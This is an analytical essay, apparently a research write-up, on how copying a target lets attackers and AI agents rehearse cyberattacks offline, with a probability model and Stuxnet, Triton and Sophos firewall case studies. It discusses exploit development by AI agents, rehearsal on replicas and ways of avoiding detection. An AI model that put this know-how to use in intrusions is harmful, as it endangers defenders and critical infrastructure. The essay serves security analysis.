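# Testing cyberattacks on copies of the target, and how far this makes digital attacks retryable

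## The irreversibility objection and the reply that targets can be copied

A cyberattack usually starts from a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid. To use it, an attacker needs an exploit, an input or program that takes advantage of the flaw to do something forbidden, such as running the attacker's own code on somebody else's machine. Security researchers call a vulnerability a zero-day if the software's maker doesn't know about it and so hasn't made a patch. Exploits seldom work the first time. An early version tends to crash the program it should take over, and its author then has to find out why, change something and run it again.

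An attacker can get the same product, install it on a private machine and fail there instead of on the system under attack. The live target is the real system, with its real users, data and defenders. A replica is a copy of all or part of the target that the attacker controls and can restore after a failure. Offline testing means trying an attack on the replica without touching the live target. An attack transfers when it works on the replica and then on the live target.

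Attackers can often copy their target and test attacks on the copy, which complicates an argument about AI agents, programs in which a language model uses software tools and chooses each action based on earlier results. Agents do very well at problems where they can try, fail and try again. Some people expect them to do much worse where a mistake is final, as it seems to be when breaking into a defended network.

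### Why trial and error needs a way back

Much of what agents do well relies on generate-and-test, which means producing many attempts, checking each with a verifier (an automatic test of whether the attempt worked) and keeping those that pass. Iyengar (2026) notes in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, citing earlier work, that the chance that at least one of N attempts is right grows smoothly with N, often over several orders of magnitude. An organisation with a good verifier can therefore improve its chance of success by using more computing power.

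The method also needs a reset, a return to the earlier state before each new attempt. This is easy for a proof or a piece of code, since one can throw the bad draft away. Actions in the world can be harder to reset. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents, splits an agent's situation into two parts. One is the agent's own context and accumulated information, which a programmer can always roll back by cutting the record short. The other is whatever the agent has changed outside itself, and whether that can be undone depends on the action. Reading a file changes nothing. Some actions can't be exactly reversed but can be repaired to an acceptable state, as when a shop refunds a payment. Others can't be repaired, or the repair would take too many resources.

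Builders of web agents ran into this problem early. A tree-search agent tries one branch of actions, steps back, and tries another. Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *WebOperator* that earlier tree-search agents assumed they could undo any action, even though websites let them submit forms and delete items. Their own agent uses a button's type and label to guess whether a click will change stored data, and delays such clicks until they seem worth the risk. After one goes through, it discards all earlier states and starts a new search from the current one. This approach helped the agent reach a 54.6% success rate on WebArena, a set of test tasks on websites. It makes the agent commit later and more selectively, but it doesn't make any action reversible.

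### The objection at full strength

The irreversibility objection holds that generate-and-test agents are limited where a wrong action ends the attempt for good. This is a strong objection for attacks on live networks. An intruder who sets off an alarm loses access, and the defenders can work out which vulnerability the intruder used, report it, and so get it closed at every other organisation that runs the same software. Extra computing power does not help, because it allows more attempts and the intruder may have only one. Verification is also unreliable, because defenders who have noticed something may watch quietly for a week, during which the intruder mistakes a failure for a success. The network changes in the meantime, partly in response to the intruder, so an intruder who can try again after a failure faces a different problem.

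Researchers who study cyber conflict have made parts of this case without referring to search. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments for a defender's advantage. Two of them fit this case closely, namely that defenders decide what the digital terrain looks like and that they can observe what happens on it.

The objection also has some measurement behind it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), researchers at METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, labelled their software tasks with sixteen "messiness factors". One factor is that the agent cannot easily return the task to its starting state. Another is that irreversible mistakes are possible. To meet the paper's definition, a fairly weak human with the right background must have more than a 20% chance of making, in the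 first half of their working time, an error that permanently lowers the score they can reach. Further factors cover environments that change on their own, opponents who exploit poor play, and tasks with no way to check an answer midway, and all five would plausibly apply to a live intrusion.

Models succeeded less often on the messier tasks, but this is only limited support for the objection. The factors were bundled together, messier tasks also tended to be longer, and the researchers had picked factors they expected to trouble the models of the day. Success rates also climbed at a similar pace on the messy and tidy tasks, whereas one would expect no improvement on the messy half if irreversibility blocked progress.

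*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) raises a related worry about verification, describing a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Part of its evidence is an experiment in which agents received the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of computing and six days. The researchers who wrote those papers rejected both of the agents' results. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, never fundamentally changed course afterwards, and spent less than half of their budget for model use. The experiment covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work.

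This worry is separate from irreversibility, though the two are easy to confuse. Nothing prevented those agents from starting again, and they had the money and time to do so, but they did not. The difference matters for cyberattacks because a replica lets the attacker reset and retry but does not always provide a way to verify success. The attacker can quickly check whether an exploit ran, but whether an intruder's behaviour would look odd to the particular people who watch a particular network is a much vaguer question, and repeatedly restoring the replica does not settle it.

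### The reply, and the limit that Heelan puts on it

The reply to the objection is that a wrong action on the live target may be final, but software can be copied, so the attacker can make the mistakes on a copy. Crashing a private installation ten thousand times uses electricity but alerts nobody, and the attacker then runs only the attempt that worked against the live target. In the vocabulary of *Revisable by Design*, the attacker has moved a piece of the outside world into the part that rolls back. Lohn makes the related point that because the cyber domain is entirely digital, directed experiments and self-play can easily generate useful training data. Outside security, some web agents learn a simulation of the websites they work on and plan inside it, which makes their planning reversible, according to the survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025).

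The security researcher Sean Heelan gives the most careful statement of the reply in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), written after he ran an experiment in which AI agents wrote exploits for a small JavaScript interpreter. He calls a hacking task "industrialised" when an organisation's output depends on how many tokens it can pay for and no longer on how many hackers it employs. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write. He names two conditions for a task to become industrialised.

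1. The agent must be able to search the space of solutions. It needs an environment to work in, suitable tools, no human help, and enough basic competence that what it learns from one step improves the next. Otherwise more tokens do not cover more ground.
2. The agent must be able to verify a solution, accurately and fast, again without a human.

In exploit development, the test environment is easy to build and verifying success takes almost no extra work. An exploit should give someone an ability they ought not to have, so a developer can run it and check for that ability. For example, if a program with no means of opening a network connection opens one, the exploit worked.

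Most of the present question depends on Heelan's third attribute, which is whether an agent can solve the problem offline and then use the solution. If it can, the task suits the large-scale search that models are already good at. If the agent has to search in the real environment, and certain actions there permanently end the search, industrialisation "may be more difficult". He puts four parts of an intrusion in this second category: gaining initial access through an exploit, lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to others in the same network), keeping the access, and using it to steal data. In each, a wrong step can get the agent thrown out of the network and perhaps expose the whole operation.

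Heelan's essay therefore contains both the reply and its limit. He puts exploit development on the easy side and initial access by means of an exploit on the hard side, and these are different tasks. An attacker needs the product to write an exploit for it, but using that exploit against one organisation's installation also means dealing with versions, settings and neighbouring defences that the attacker may know only in part. Heelan grants that his experiment provides less evidence about the hard tasks, though he would find it strange if they proved impossible for models that can automate programming and system administration.

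Others are more optimistic about the attacker's prospects. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, Ptacek (2026) argues that exploit research suits agents almost as well as any problem could. Models have absorbed enormous amounts of source code and the documented classes of bug, each trial either succeeds or fails, and an agent will keep searching for as long as it is told to. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* emphasises feedback. An agent that sees the result of each run can improve an exploit step by step, from a crash to a full chain, and defences that worked mainly by being tedious to get around lose much of their value. On this view, exploit development is on the verifiable side of the chasm that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe. It should then improve quickly because, as Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues observe in *Open-world evaluations for measuring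 frontier AI capabilities*, whatever is precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for.

Ptacek also reports colleagues' doubts. One expected layered defences to keep exploitation difficult even after agents have made vulnerabilities easy to find. Another wondered whether agents could reproduce techniques that nobody has written down. Both doubts are about whether agents can find a working attack, not whether an attack that works on the researcher's machine will work on anybody else's.

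### A small model

A little arithmetic keeps finding and transferring apart. Take an attacker who has only the live target. Each attempt succeeds with chance *s*, ends the operation for good with chance *d*, and otherwise leaves things as they were, so that the attacker can try again. Success on the first attempt has chance *s*, success on the second has chance (1 − *s* − *d*) × *s*, and so on. The whole series adds up to

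*s* / (*s* + *d*).

Patience does not appear in the formula. What counts is how likely success is compared with disaster.

Now give the attacker a replica. Let *F* be the chance that an offline search finds an attack that works on the replica, and *t* the chance that this attack transfers. The attacker then goes to the live target once, and succeeds with chance

*F* × *t*.

If the offline search consists of *N* independent tries that each work with chance *p*, then *F* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

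The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real operation. Suppose a live attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of failing in a way that ends the operation. The attacker's overall chance of success is then 0.05 / 0.25, or 20%, and the operation lasts four attempts on average, whether it succeeds or fails. Each attempt on the replica also has a 5% chance of success, but the attacker makes a hundred of them, which gives *F* = 0.994.

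| How the attacker searches | Assumptions | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Live only, failures harmless | *s* = 0.05, *d* = 0 | 100%, eventually |
| Live only, some failures fatal | *s* = 0.05, *d* = 0.20 | 20% |
| Live only, every failure fatal | *s* = 0.05, *d* = 0.95 | 5% |
| Replica, then one live use | *F* = 0.994, *t* = 0.7 | about 70% |
| Replica, then one live use | *F* = 0.994, *t* = 0.2 | about 20% |

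The replica helps the attacker a great deal when *t* is 0.7, but when *t* is 0.2 it gives no advantage over attacking the live target directly, even with a hundred safe tries and near-certain success in the laboratory. The break-even value of *t* depends on *d*. If every failure is fatal to the attack, as the strongest form of the objection assumes, an attacker with only the live target has a 5% chance of success, and even the poor replica raises that to 20%. If failures are harmless, the attacker doesn't need a replica.

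The figure of 0.994 may be too high, because it assumes that the tries are independent, and real tries tend to fail together. Iyengar gives an example from mathematics in which the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from one test set 27% of the time. If its tries were independent, it would have a 96% chance of at least one correct answer in ten. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. In an extreme case, an attacker's agent might be able to exploit one vulnerability in ten half the time and the other nine never, which still averages 5%. A hundred tries at a vulnerability drawn at random would then give *F* = 0.10. Varying the tries helps somewhat. Ptacek describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, searches a project for vulnerabilities by repeatedly giving an agent the same request with a different source file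 as the starting point, which stops the runs from all settling on the same ideas.

### Why more tries do not improve the copy

More offline tries raise *F*, though less quickly than the simple formula suggests. They do not raise *t*, however. If the replica runs version 4.1 of a product and the live target runs 4.2, the maker may have rearranged the code that the exploit relies on. A hundred tries against 4.1 can't show whether the exploit works on 4.2, and neither could a million.

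Seen this way, the replica is an imperfect verifier, and an attack that works on it but fails on the live target is a false positive. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the same problem in ordinary programming. They had models write at least 200 solutions to each task in a well-known benchmark, kept those that passed the benchmark's own tests, and ran those on a much larger hidden set of tests. Some failed, and solutions from weaker models failed more often. More sampling could not close this gap, however large the computing budget, because it only produces more programs that pass the first set of tests. Iyengar's formula for this kind of selection has the same form as *F* × *t*. It multiplies the chance that the verifier accepts something by the share of accepted answers that are right. More samples push the first factor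 towards one, but the overall chance of success cannot exceed the second.

Making many attempts can even worsen results. In experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, the problems that needed many attempts tended to be harder, and false positives are more common on harder problems. When false positives were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for weak models it was sometimes zero. An attacker who uses up a zero-day in a failed live attack suffers a heavy penalty of this kind.

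These numbers should not be applied to replicas, though, because the benchmark's tests were only a handful of examples, and a replica that runs the real program is a much stricter test. Even so, software checks that look solid can mislead. Brown and colleagues (2024) warned in *Large Language Monkeys* that software tests can pass wrong answers and fail right ones, and the speaker in an AI Engineer conference talk (2026) said the first design problem in training models for security work is getting the success check right.

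Attackers can raise *t* by making a better copy or by varying the copy on purpose. For example, memory randomisation places code and data at unpredictable addresses each time a program or machine starts, so an exploit that relies on fixed addresses may work on the replica and then fail on the live target. But the replica has the same defence, so the attacker can restart it a thousand times and keep only an exploit that works with whatever layout comes up. Attackers can therefore practise against unpredictability if the replica reproduces it, but not against a monitoring product that they don't know the target has installed.

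To find out about that product they need reconnaissance, which means learning what systems, versions and settings a target has. They can do some of this from public sources. The rest requires contact with the live target, and each contact adds back a little of the *d* that the replica was meant to avoid. A live use that fails without ending the operation also sets them back, but it may reveal what was wrong with the copy.

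The model also covers only the step that the attacker rehearsed. If the exploit has to be followed by four further steps on the live network, each with an 80% chance of working unnoticed, the overall chance of success falls from 70% to below 30%. This calculation multiplies the odds for the two sides of an intrusion that Heelan distinguishes.

The benefit of copying a target therefore depends on what the attacker copied and left out, and on how closely the copied part matched the real one. It also depends on how much money and time the copy took to build, how much that work exposed the attacker, and which steps the attacker still had to try for the first time on the live target.

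## Stuxnet and Triton: testing attacks on industrial equipment

Attackers can easily copy the program that runs on an industrial controller, but an attack meant to damage a factory also has to work on valves, motors and gas. Rehearsing it therefore takes physical equipment, and a rotor that shatters in a test has to be replaced. This makes it harder to fail on a replica and then succeed on the real plant. The Stuxnet worm attacked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, and the Triton malware twice shut down a Saudi refinery. There is evidence that the attackers in both cases practised on copied equipment first, but they still ended up experimenting on the live plants.

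### How the worm attacked the centrifuges

Iran enriched uranium at Natanz in gas centrifuges, whose rotors spin uranium gas very fast to concentrate the rare isotope that reactors and bombs need. It connected them in groups called cascades, each of which had 164 centrifuges in the years of the attack. Iran's model, the IR-1, was based on a European design stolen by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, and it broke often. Ralph Langner, an industrial-security specialist who analysed the worm's code, writes in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that Iran could make centrifuges faster than they crashed. He writes that Iran also fitted each one with fast valves that cut it off from its neighbours when it started to fail, so that the rest of the cascade could keep running. Because the plant expected centrifuges to break, sabotage was easier to hide there.

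The worm targeted the industrial controllers at Natanz, small dedicated computers that run equipment such as valves and motors. These were not connected to the internet, so Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, reasoned that Stuxnet would have had to arrive on a removable drive, possibly carried in by an unwitting employee. The better-known version then changed the speed of the rotors. For 15 minutes it drove them towards a speed near the limit of what their aluminium could withstand. About 27 days later it slowed them for 50 minutes, with a target speed close to zero, and then returned them to normal speed. After another 27 days the cycle began again.

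Each attack switched off the warnings that should have alerted the plant's operators. The worm also recorded readings from normal operation and played them back to the control room during an attack, which Schneier (2011), in *More Stuxnet News*, compares to replaying an old security tape during a bank robbery.

### The reported tests at Dimona

The attackers had to know how these particular rotors behave when a motor speeds them up and slows them down. *Israeli Test on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay* (Broad, Markoff and Sanger, 2011), published in *The New York Times* in January 2011, reported that Israel had tested the worm at Dimona, the desert complex at the centre of its unacknowledged nuclear weapons programme, where it had spun centrifuges "virtually identical" to those at Natanz. The article described the testing as part of a joint effort with the United States. An American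 expert on nuclear intelligence told the reporters that the worm had been effective because the Israelis had tried it out.

This entire account comes from unnamed intelligence and military experts. American and Israeli officials refused to talk publicly about Dimona, and neither government has confirmed the tests. The New York Times could not establish when Israel had obtained centrifuges of this type, or whether it got them from Europe, from Khan's black market or in some other way. The article described their number only as "row upon row".

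Langner divides an attack like Stuxnet into three layers: the ordinary computers the malware spreads through, the control systems it manipulates, and the machinery it breaks. Computerworld's *Israel tested Stuxnet worm, says report* describes the Dimona tests as covering both the centrifuges and their control systems, so if the account is right, they reproduced the second and third layers. A test hall in Israel could not reproduce the first, which included the Iranian staff, their laptops and the drives they carried into the plant. It also could not show how long the people at Natanz would keep attributing the failures to bad luck.

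### How far the attack transferred

Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that tracks nuclear programmes, worked this out from the quarterly reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visited the plant. The loss was a little under 12% of the 8,692 centrifuges installed at the peak. Broad and colleagues put it at roughly a fifth. The two figures may count different things, since Iran disconnected eleven cascades in the worst-affected part of the plant, which held 1,804 centrifuges, or 21% of the peak.

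It is not certain that Stuxnet broke the centrifuges. President Ahmadinejad admitted that hostile software had caused problems for a limited number of them, and the timing fits. But IR-1 centrifuges could fail at about 10% a year without sabotage, and a badly made batch might explain a cluster of crashes. Output of enriched uranium rose during those months, although it stayed well below what the machines should have achieved. Langner adds that no outsider knows how many controllers the worm infected. Albright and colleagues conclude that Stuxnet failed if it was meant to destroy every centrifuge quickly, but may have succeeded for a while if it was meant to break a limited number and slow Iran down without being noticed.

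Several features of the real plant could have weakened an attack that had worked in a test hall. The speed attack started only if the worm found enough motor drives of two particular makes. Iran bought its drives from several suppliers, often by smuggling, so some cascades may not have had enough of the right ones. Albright and colleagues suggest this as one reason another large part of the plant showed no obvious damage. Safety systems that the worm did not control may also have emptied the gas from the centrifuges before they crashed. The worm's figure for normal speed matched the design speed of the IR-1 centrifuge, but an official close to the inspectors told Albright's group that Iran often ran its centrifuges about 5% slower to reduce the strain on them.

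These mismatches don't mean the copy was bad. The inspectors did not know which drives Natanz used, so if the plant was the target, the worm's makers had better information than the agency with legal access to it. Even with that information and, apparently, a hall full of the right machines, their results at the plant were partial and hard to interpret.

### An earlier attack through the valves

The security company Symantec later identified a version of Stuxnet that predated the speed attack. It was apparently active by late 2007 and closed valves instead of changing rotor speeds. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2013) explains what this version would have done to the centrifuges. In six of the 18 cascades in a section of the plant, it closed the valves used to isolate broken centrifuges. It did this to 110 of the 164 centrifuges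 in each cascade while gas kept flowing in, so pressure rose in the other 54. One condition for ending the attack was that pressure near the inlet reached five times its normal value. At about that pressure, the gas can turn solid on the wall of the spinning rotor and unbalance it.

The institute estimated that this would destroy up to about 30 machines in a cascade, or 18%, if those around the inlet survived. Early in the plant's life, Iran lost up to 20% of its centrifuges, far more than it had expected. That is close to the estimate, but the institute acknowledges that incompetent operators could have caused the same losses.

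Sources disagree about why the attackers changed their method. The institute's explanation is that they wanted to destroy more centrifuges than the valves allowed, which would mean that the live plant had exposed a weakness that testing had missed or misjudged. Langner thinks that at some time in 2008 or 2009 they realised they were conducting the first field experiment with a new class of weapon, and came to care less about being discovered than about finding out what it could do. On his account, they were using the live plant for testing. In both accounts the attackers returned to the same target with a different method, which would be unexpected if the irreversibility objection were right.

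The attackers could come back because nobody had recognised the earlier version. In 2007 someone uploaded a sample to VirusTotal, which checks files against many antivirus products, but no antivirus company understood what it was.

Results were harder to judge at Natanz, though, than on a test stand, where an engineer can watch a rotor fail. The attackers had to rely on whatever intelligence they had, and perhaps on the same inspection reports that Albright's group used. Those reports came out every three months and did not separate any sabotage from ordinary breakage. An attacker who retries on a live plant in this way waits a long time for one uncertain result.

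The *New York Times* article placed the Dimona tests in the two years before January 2011. Those dates fit the speed attack but are too late for the valve attack, which was already active in 2007. If the attackers tested the valve attack on real machines, they did so before that period or somewhere other than Dimona.

### What it costs to copy a cascade

Langner is confident that Stuxnet's developers tested it on real machines. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes his estimate that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack. He says most of that money went into the valve attack, which required the developers to build a fully working mock-up of an IR-1 cascade and run it on real uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment. Langner inferred this from the design of the code, without access to financial records. His inference doesn't depend on the unnamed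 sources behind the Dimona story, so it gives some separate support to the idea that a physical replica existed.

A full test of the speed attack wrecks the replica's centrifuge, so unlike with a copied program, somebody has to clear away the debris and install another centrifuge before the next try. In the small model of the previous section, an attacker made a hundred tries on the replica at almost no cost. Here a hundred tries could damage a hundred machines of a type that few governments can obtain. The attacker will make far fewer tries, and will need better engineers to learn from each one.

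Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and technology studies at Cornell University, argues in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) that intelligence was the main cost of Stuxnet, and that both sides spent more on skilled labour than on technology. Engineers pass on much of the knowledge needed to run an industrial process without writing it down, so an outsider who wants to know the methods and settings Iran used to control the pressure in its centrifuges needs human spies. An attacker has to pay for this intelligence before paying to build a copy, because even someone who owned a thousand IR-1 centrifuges could connect them differently from those at Natanz.

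Slayton concludes that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the country's nuclear programme by less than three months. But she judges that both sides valued the outcome far more than what they spent, so the cost would not have deterred them. The cost of building a physical replica will likewise not deter a state that wants one badly enough.

Langner does not think future attackers need to be states. In his view, Stuxnet was so expensive because its makers insisted that the damage look like unreliable equipment, and an attacker willing to break things openly can do without the mock-up. He and Slayton disagree less than it seems, because Slayton's argument concerns precise physical effects, especially covert sabotage, while Langner describes what attackers can do if they don't care about precision. An attacker needs a better copy when more has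 to go right during the attack, and staying hidden adds a great deal to what has to go right.

### Triton and the safety controller

The people behind Triton also wanted to stay hidden. They targeted the safety controllers at the Petro Rabigh refinery on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. A safety controller is a computer separate from the ones that run the plant day to day. It shuts the process down in a predictable way when conditions go out of range, and it is the last automatic defence against an explosion or a fire (Di Pinto, Dragoni and Carcano, 2018, *TRITON*). Because the controller itself may fail, its builders give it several main processors and constant self-checks, and design it to fail safely. The refinery used Triconex, a widely sold model made by Schneider Electric.

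Taking over a safety controller does not by itself damage anything. The plant keeps running without its protection, so a later fault, accidental or deliberate, can escalate. An indictment that the U.S. Department of Justice (2022) made public in *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns Targeting Critical Infrastructure Worldwide* alleges that this was the plan. It accuses a programmer at a research institute of the Russian defence ministry of working with others to design Triton to let the safety systems act unsafely while they appeared to work normally. No court has tried these allegations.

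During the Triton attack, the safety controllers stopped the refinery at 7:43 in the evening on 4 August 2017. The engineers on shift saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor, according to Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), which reconstructs the attack from public reports, says six controllers started a safety shutdown because their redundant processors failed a check that they held the same program code. The refinery was shut down for ten days and lost an estimated $938,000 in revenue.

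Because the controller was built to fail safely, the attackers' error was highly conspicuous, though it didn't cause an accident. Investigators still don't know exactly what the error was. Di Pinto and colleagues consider two possibilities, that loading the malware into the controller's memory set off the alarm, or that a further program crashed when the attackers ran it. They lean towards the second. Nobody has recovered that program, which was the part meant to affect the refinery, so its purpose is also unknown.

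### The first shutdown

The August shutdown was the second. Idaho National Laboratory dates the first to 2 June, when Triton accidentally tripped a single safety controller and halted the refinery for a week. According to the irreversibility objection, this should have ended the attack, because the people running the refinery were bound to look for the cause.

An investigation of the June shutdown wrongly blamed a malfunction. The best account comes from Julian Gutmanis, an industrial security specialist who responded to the August outage and described it at a conference in 2019. CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) reports him saying that the June shutdown came on a weekend evening with a skeleton crew on duty. The investigation covered mechanics and engineering but not the possibility of an attack, and the refinery restarted. Gutmanis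 called this "a missed opportunity" to identify the attackers and prevent the August outage.

Gutmanis was not at the refinery in June, so his account of that shutdown relies on what he learned there later, but the other accounts agree with him on the main facts. The indictment attributes two separate emergency shutdowns to the malware, and Idaho National Laboratory's study also reports that the June shutdown was mistaken for a mechanical fault. The accounts differ on smaller matters. The laboratory's study attributes the wrong diagnosis to the refinery's engineers in one place and to Schneider Electric's in another, and Gutmanis remembered both outages as lasting about a week. None of this casts doubt on the central point that the attackers' first attempt failed and caused an emergency shutdown, yet they kept their access and got a second live attempt.

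The attackers kept working on their tool between the two shutdowns. TechTarget reported that FireEye, the security company the refinery hired after the August outage, found that they had tried several times to get working code onto the controllers and had carried on when the attempts failed. The files that Di Pinto and colleagues examined suggest that this work continued until the day the controllers tripped, 4 August. Parts of the malware carry timestamps from 3 August, and one from the morning of the 4th. Timestamps are weak evidence, because an attacker can alter them and repackaging a program can renew them. If these are genuine, the attackers were still rebuilding their tool hours before the shutdown that exposed them.

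The second attempt went worse than the first, tripping six controllers instead of one. The refinery had misdiagnosed the June trip, which gave the attackers another try but no information about what they had done wrong. They may have misunderstood it as badly as the refinery did. This time Gutmanis found the attack tools on the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. He said the attackers had become complacent after so long inside the network and had left the tools there.

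### What the attackers had tested beforehand

The attackers had probably tested Triton before they reached the safety system. According to Help Net Security's *TRITON attackers detected at another critical infrastructure facility*, FireEye argues that they used Triton soon after gaining access to that system, so they must have built and tested it in advance, with access to hardware and software that is not widely available. The controllers also use a communication protocol that Schneider Electric had never publicly documented, so someone had to work it out from the equipment or its software.

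It is not known where the attackers got this equipment. SecurityWeek suggests that they may have bought it or borrowed it from a utility owned by their government, and that they may have stolen the software from a company that uses such controllers. It is also unclear how complete their test system was, because no outsider has described it. The alarm came from a comparison between processors, so a test system without the full set of processors, or with a simpler program than the refinery's, might never have raised it, though this is a guess.

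The record shows that the attackers had rehearsed only part of the attack. They could communicate with the controllers and write to their memory, which would work the same way on any Triconex of the right version. But they repeatedly failed to develop code that would run inside this refinery's controllers while those controllers kept operating normally. They seem to have had no adequate copy for that part, so they developed it on the live target, where they could judge success only by the refinery's alarms.

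### Rebuilding the controller

Di Pinto, Dragoni and Carcano of Nozomi Networks, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, set out to learn how hard the preparation had been. They began by trying to buy the same controller, and estimated the necessary budget at $5,000 to $10,000. The manufacturer sold new equipment at a higher price, but they found used and sometimes new parts on ordinary e-commerce sites. They searched the internet for the software and manuals, and asked people who worked with such systems. They could not find the set of cables that links the controller to the equipment it supervises, so they joined the two circuit boards directly, which worked.

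The researchers' buying decisions illustrate two limits of testing attacks on physical replicas. They considered buying several controllers, partly to take one apart and partly in case they ruined one. A ruined controller has to be replaced, whereas a copy of a program can be restored in seconds. They also needed the right generation of the product. Newer Triconex models use a different processor, and the version of Triton they studied does not work on those, so they would have learned nothing useful about the refinery by testing on one.

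Once the system was running, the researchers attached an air compressor and a balloon. The controller supervised a cycle in which the compressor filled the balloon and let it down again. They then used Triton's own capabilities to change how the controller supervised the cycle, and the balloon swelled until it burst. The researchers got further than the attackers are known to have got, because their controller accepted the malicious change and kept running while the equipment it was supposed to protect destroyed itself.

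From this they concluded that creating malware like Triton does not take the resources of a state. The demonstration supports a narrower claim, that a working replica of the controller can be bought for a few thousand dollars. The researchers started their analysis by taking apart the attackers' malware, which the attackers had to produce without a model to follow. The researchers also invented the process that their controller supervised, so they knew which instruction to change and what would follow. Nobody gave the attackers a description of the refinery, which is much more complicated than the balloon in the demonstration. Di Pinto and colleagues note that carrying out an attack depends on the defences, network and equipment of each site, and they limit their claim to developing the malware.

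A physical replica was therefore much harder to obtain for Stuxnet than for Triton. Commercial safety controllers are mass-produced, and anyone can order one. Israel obtained a cascade of IR-1 centrifuges by means still unknown, according to *The New York Times*. In both cases, the hardest part to copy was how the plant's owners had connected the device, what they ran on it and how they reacted when it malfunctioned.

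### When a failure ends an operation

The model in the previous section gave an attacker with only the live target a chance of success of *s* / (*s* + *d*), where *d* is the chance that an attempt ends the operation for good. Triton shows that *d* has two parts. An attempt has to fail visibly, and the defenders have to recognise the failure as an attack. If the first has chance *v* and the second has chance *u* once the first has happened, then

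*d* = *v* × *u*.

With the same illustrative numbers as before, a 5% chance of success per attempt and a 20% chance of visible failure, the attacker's overall chance of success is 20% if the defenders recognise every visible failure, 33% if they recognise half, and 71% if they recognise only one in ten. The attacker's skill and the replica are the same in all three cases. The formula overstates the attacker's chances in one respect, because it assumes that the next attempt is as likely to work as the last. At the refinery, the chance that another attempt would work may have been close to zero until the attackers understood their mistake.

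The makers of Stuxnet worked to keep *u* low. They chose a plant where machines broke constantly, made their damage look like more of the same and showed the operators false readings. Langner estimates that this took more than half of the development budget. Triton's makers had also planned for secrecy, but once their malware had stopped the refinery, they depended on the luck of a small crew and investigators who did not ask about hackers. An attacker can't count on such luck, though it may be more common in industrial plants than in office networks, because machinery breaks down by itself and engineers investigating a stoppage look first for the causes they know.

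Once defenders do understand a failed attack, the attacker can lose more than one target. After August, analysts took the malware apart and published what they found, and Nozomi's researchers released a tool that could detect it. The attackers carried on. The indictment alleges that in 2018 they studied similar refineries in the United States and tried without success to break into the company that owned them. FireEye also found the group inside a second industrial site, with a new set of custom tools. CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the European Union's institutions, notes that the intruders had reportedly spent almost a year in that network before they reached the workstation for the safety system. They could have been caught at any point in that time, however well they had rehearsed.

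Some people in the industry have wondered whether the group used the Saudi refinery to practise for targets that mattered more to it. There is no direct evidence for this, and Gutmanis said only that, if it is true, he is sure the group is building more advanced tools. If so, one victim's live system served as a replica of the next victim's. Such a replica is cheap and perfectly realistic, but its owner may notice the intrusion, and a close look in June would have ended the practice early. Idaho National Laboratory counted 41 observable signs of the intrusion before the August shutdown and judged 14 of them fairly easy to notice. It estimates that the refinery could have used those to understand what was happening in less than ten days. The laboratory already knew the whole story when it made that count, but the engineers who restarted the plant in June did not.

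## Firewalls and endpoint security products bought as test targets

A firewall is much easier to copy than a refinery. It filters the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, and its maker sells the same software to every customer, either on a physical device or as a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs inside a real one). An attacker who buys one has most of what they need to copy the target's firewall, and can restore the copy quickly after a failed attempt. Attackers can also obtain endpoint security products, which companies install on each computer to detect and stop malicious activity.

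However, these products connect to their makers to fetch updates, check licences and send telemetry, which is data about how they are running. Data about an attacker's failures on a replica may therefore reach the company that will write the patch. Sophos, a British security company, has described in detail how this happened to groups based in China that attacked its firewalls from 2020 onwards. It calls its investigation of these groups Pacific Rim.

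### What an attacker's test lab looks like

In June 2020 attackers began using a new exploit on Sophos firewalls. When Sophos searched its older records, it found that someone had already used the exploit on 9 April, on a single firewall that probably belonged to the attackers. Its analysts examined that device and others that shared its internet address, and found several signs of a test lab:

- Someone often switched the devices off and on.
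- Their firmware, the software built into them, kept returning to earlier versions, as it does when someone restores a saved snapshot of the disk.
- There were many devices, some physical and some virtual, and their firmware versions differed and changed often.
- Very few computers were connected behind them.
- They reached the internet through another maker's router, and their owners had registered them with free webmail addresses.

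Most of these signs come from using the firewall as a test copy of the target. Restoring a snapshot resets the device between attempts, as generate-and-test requires, and running many versions raises the chance that an attack will transfer to a customer's device. Ordinary customers want their firewalls to stay switched on and rarely change the firmware, so the lab stood out once somebody looked.

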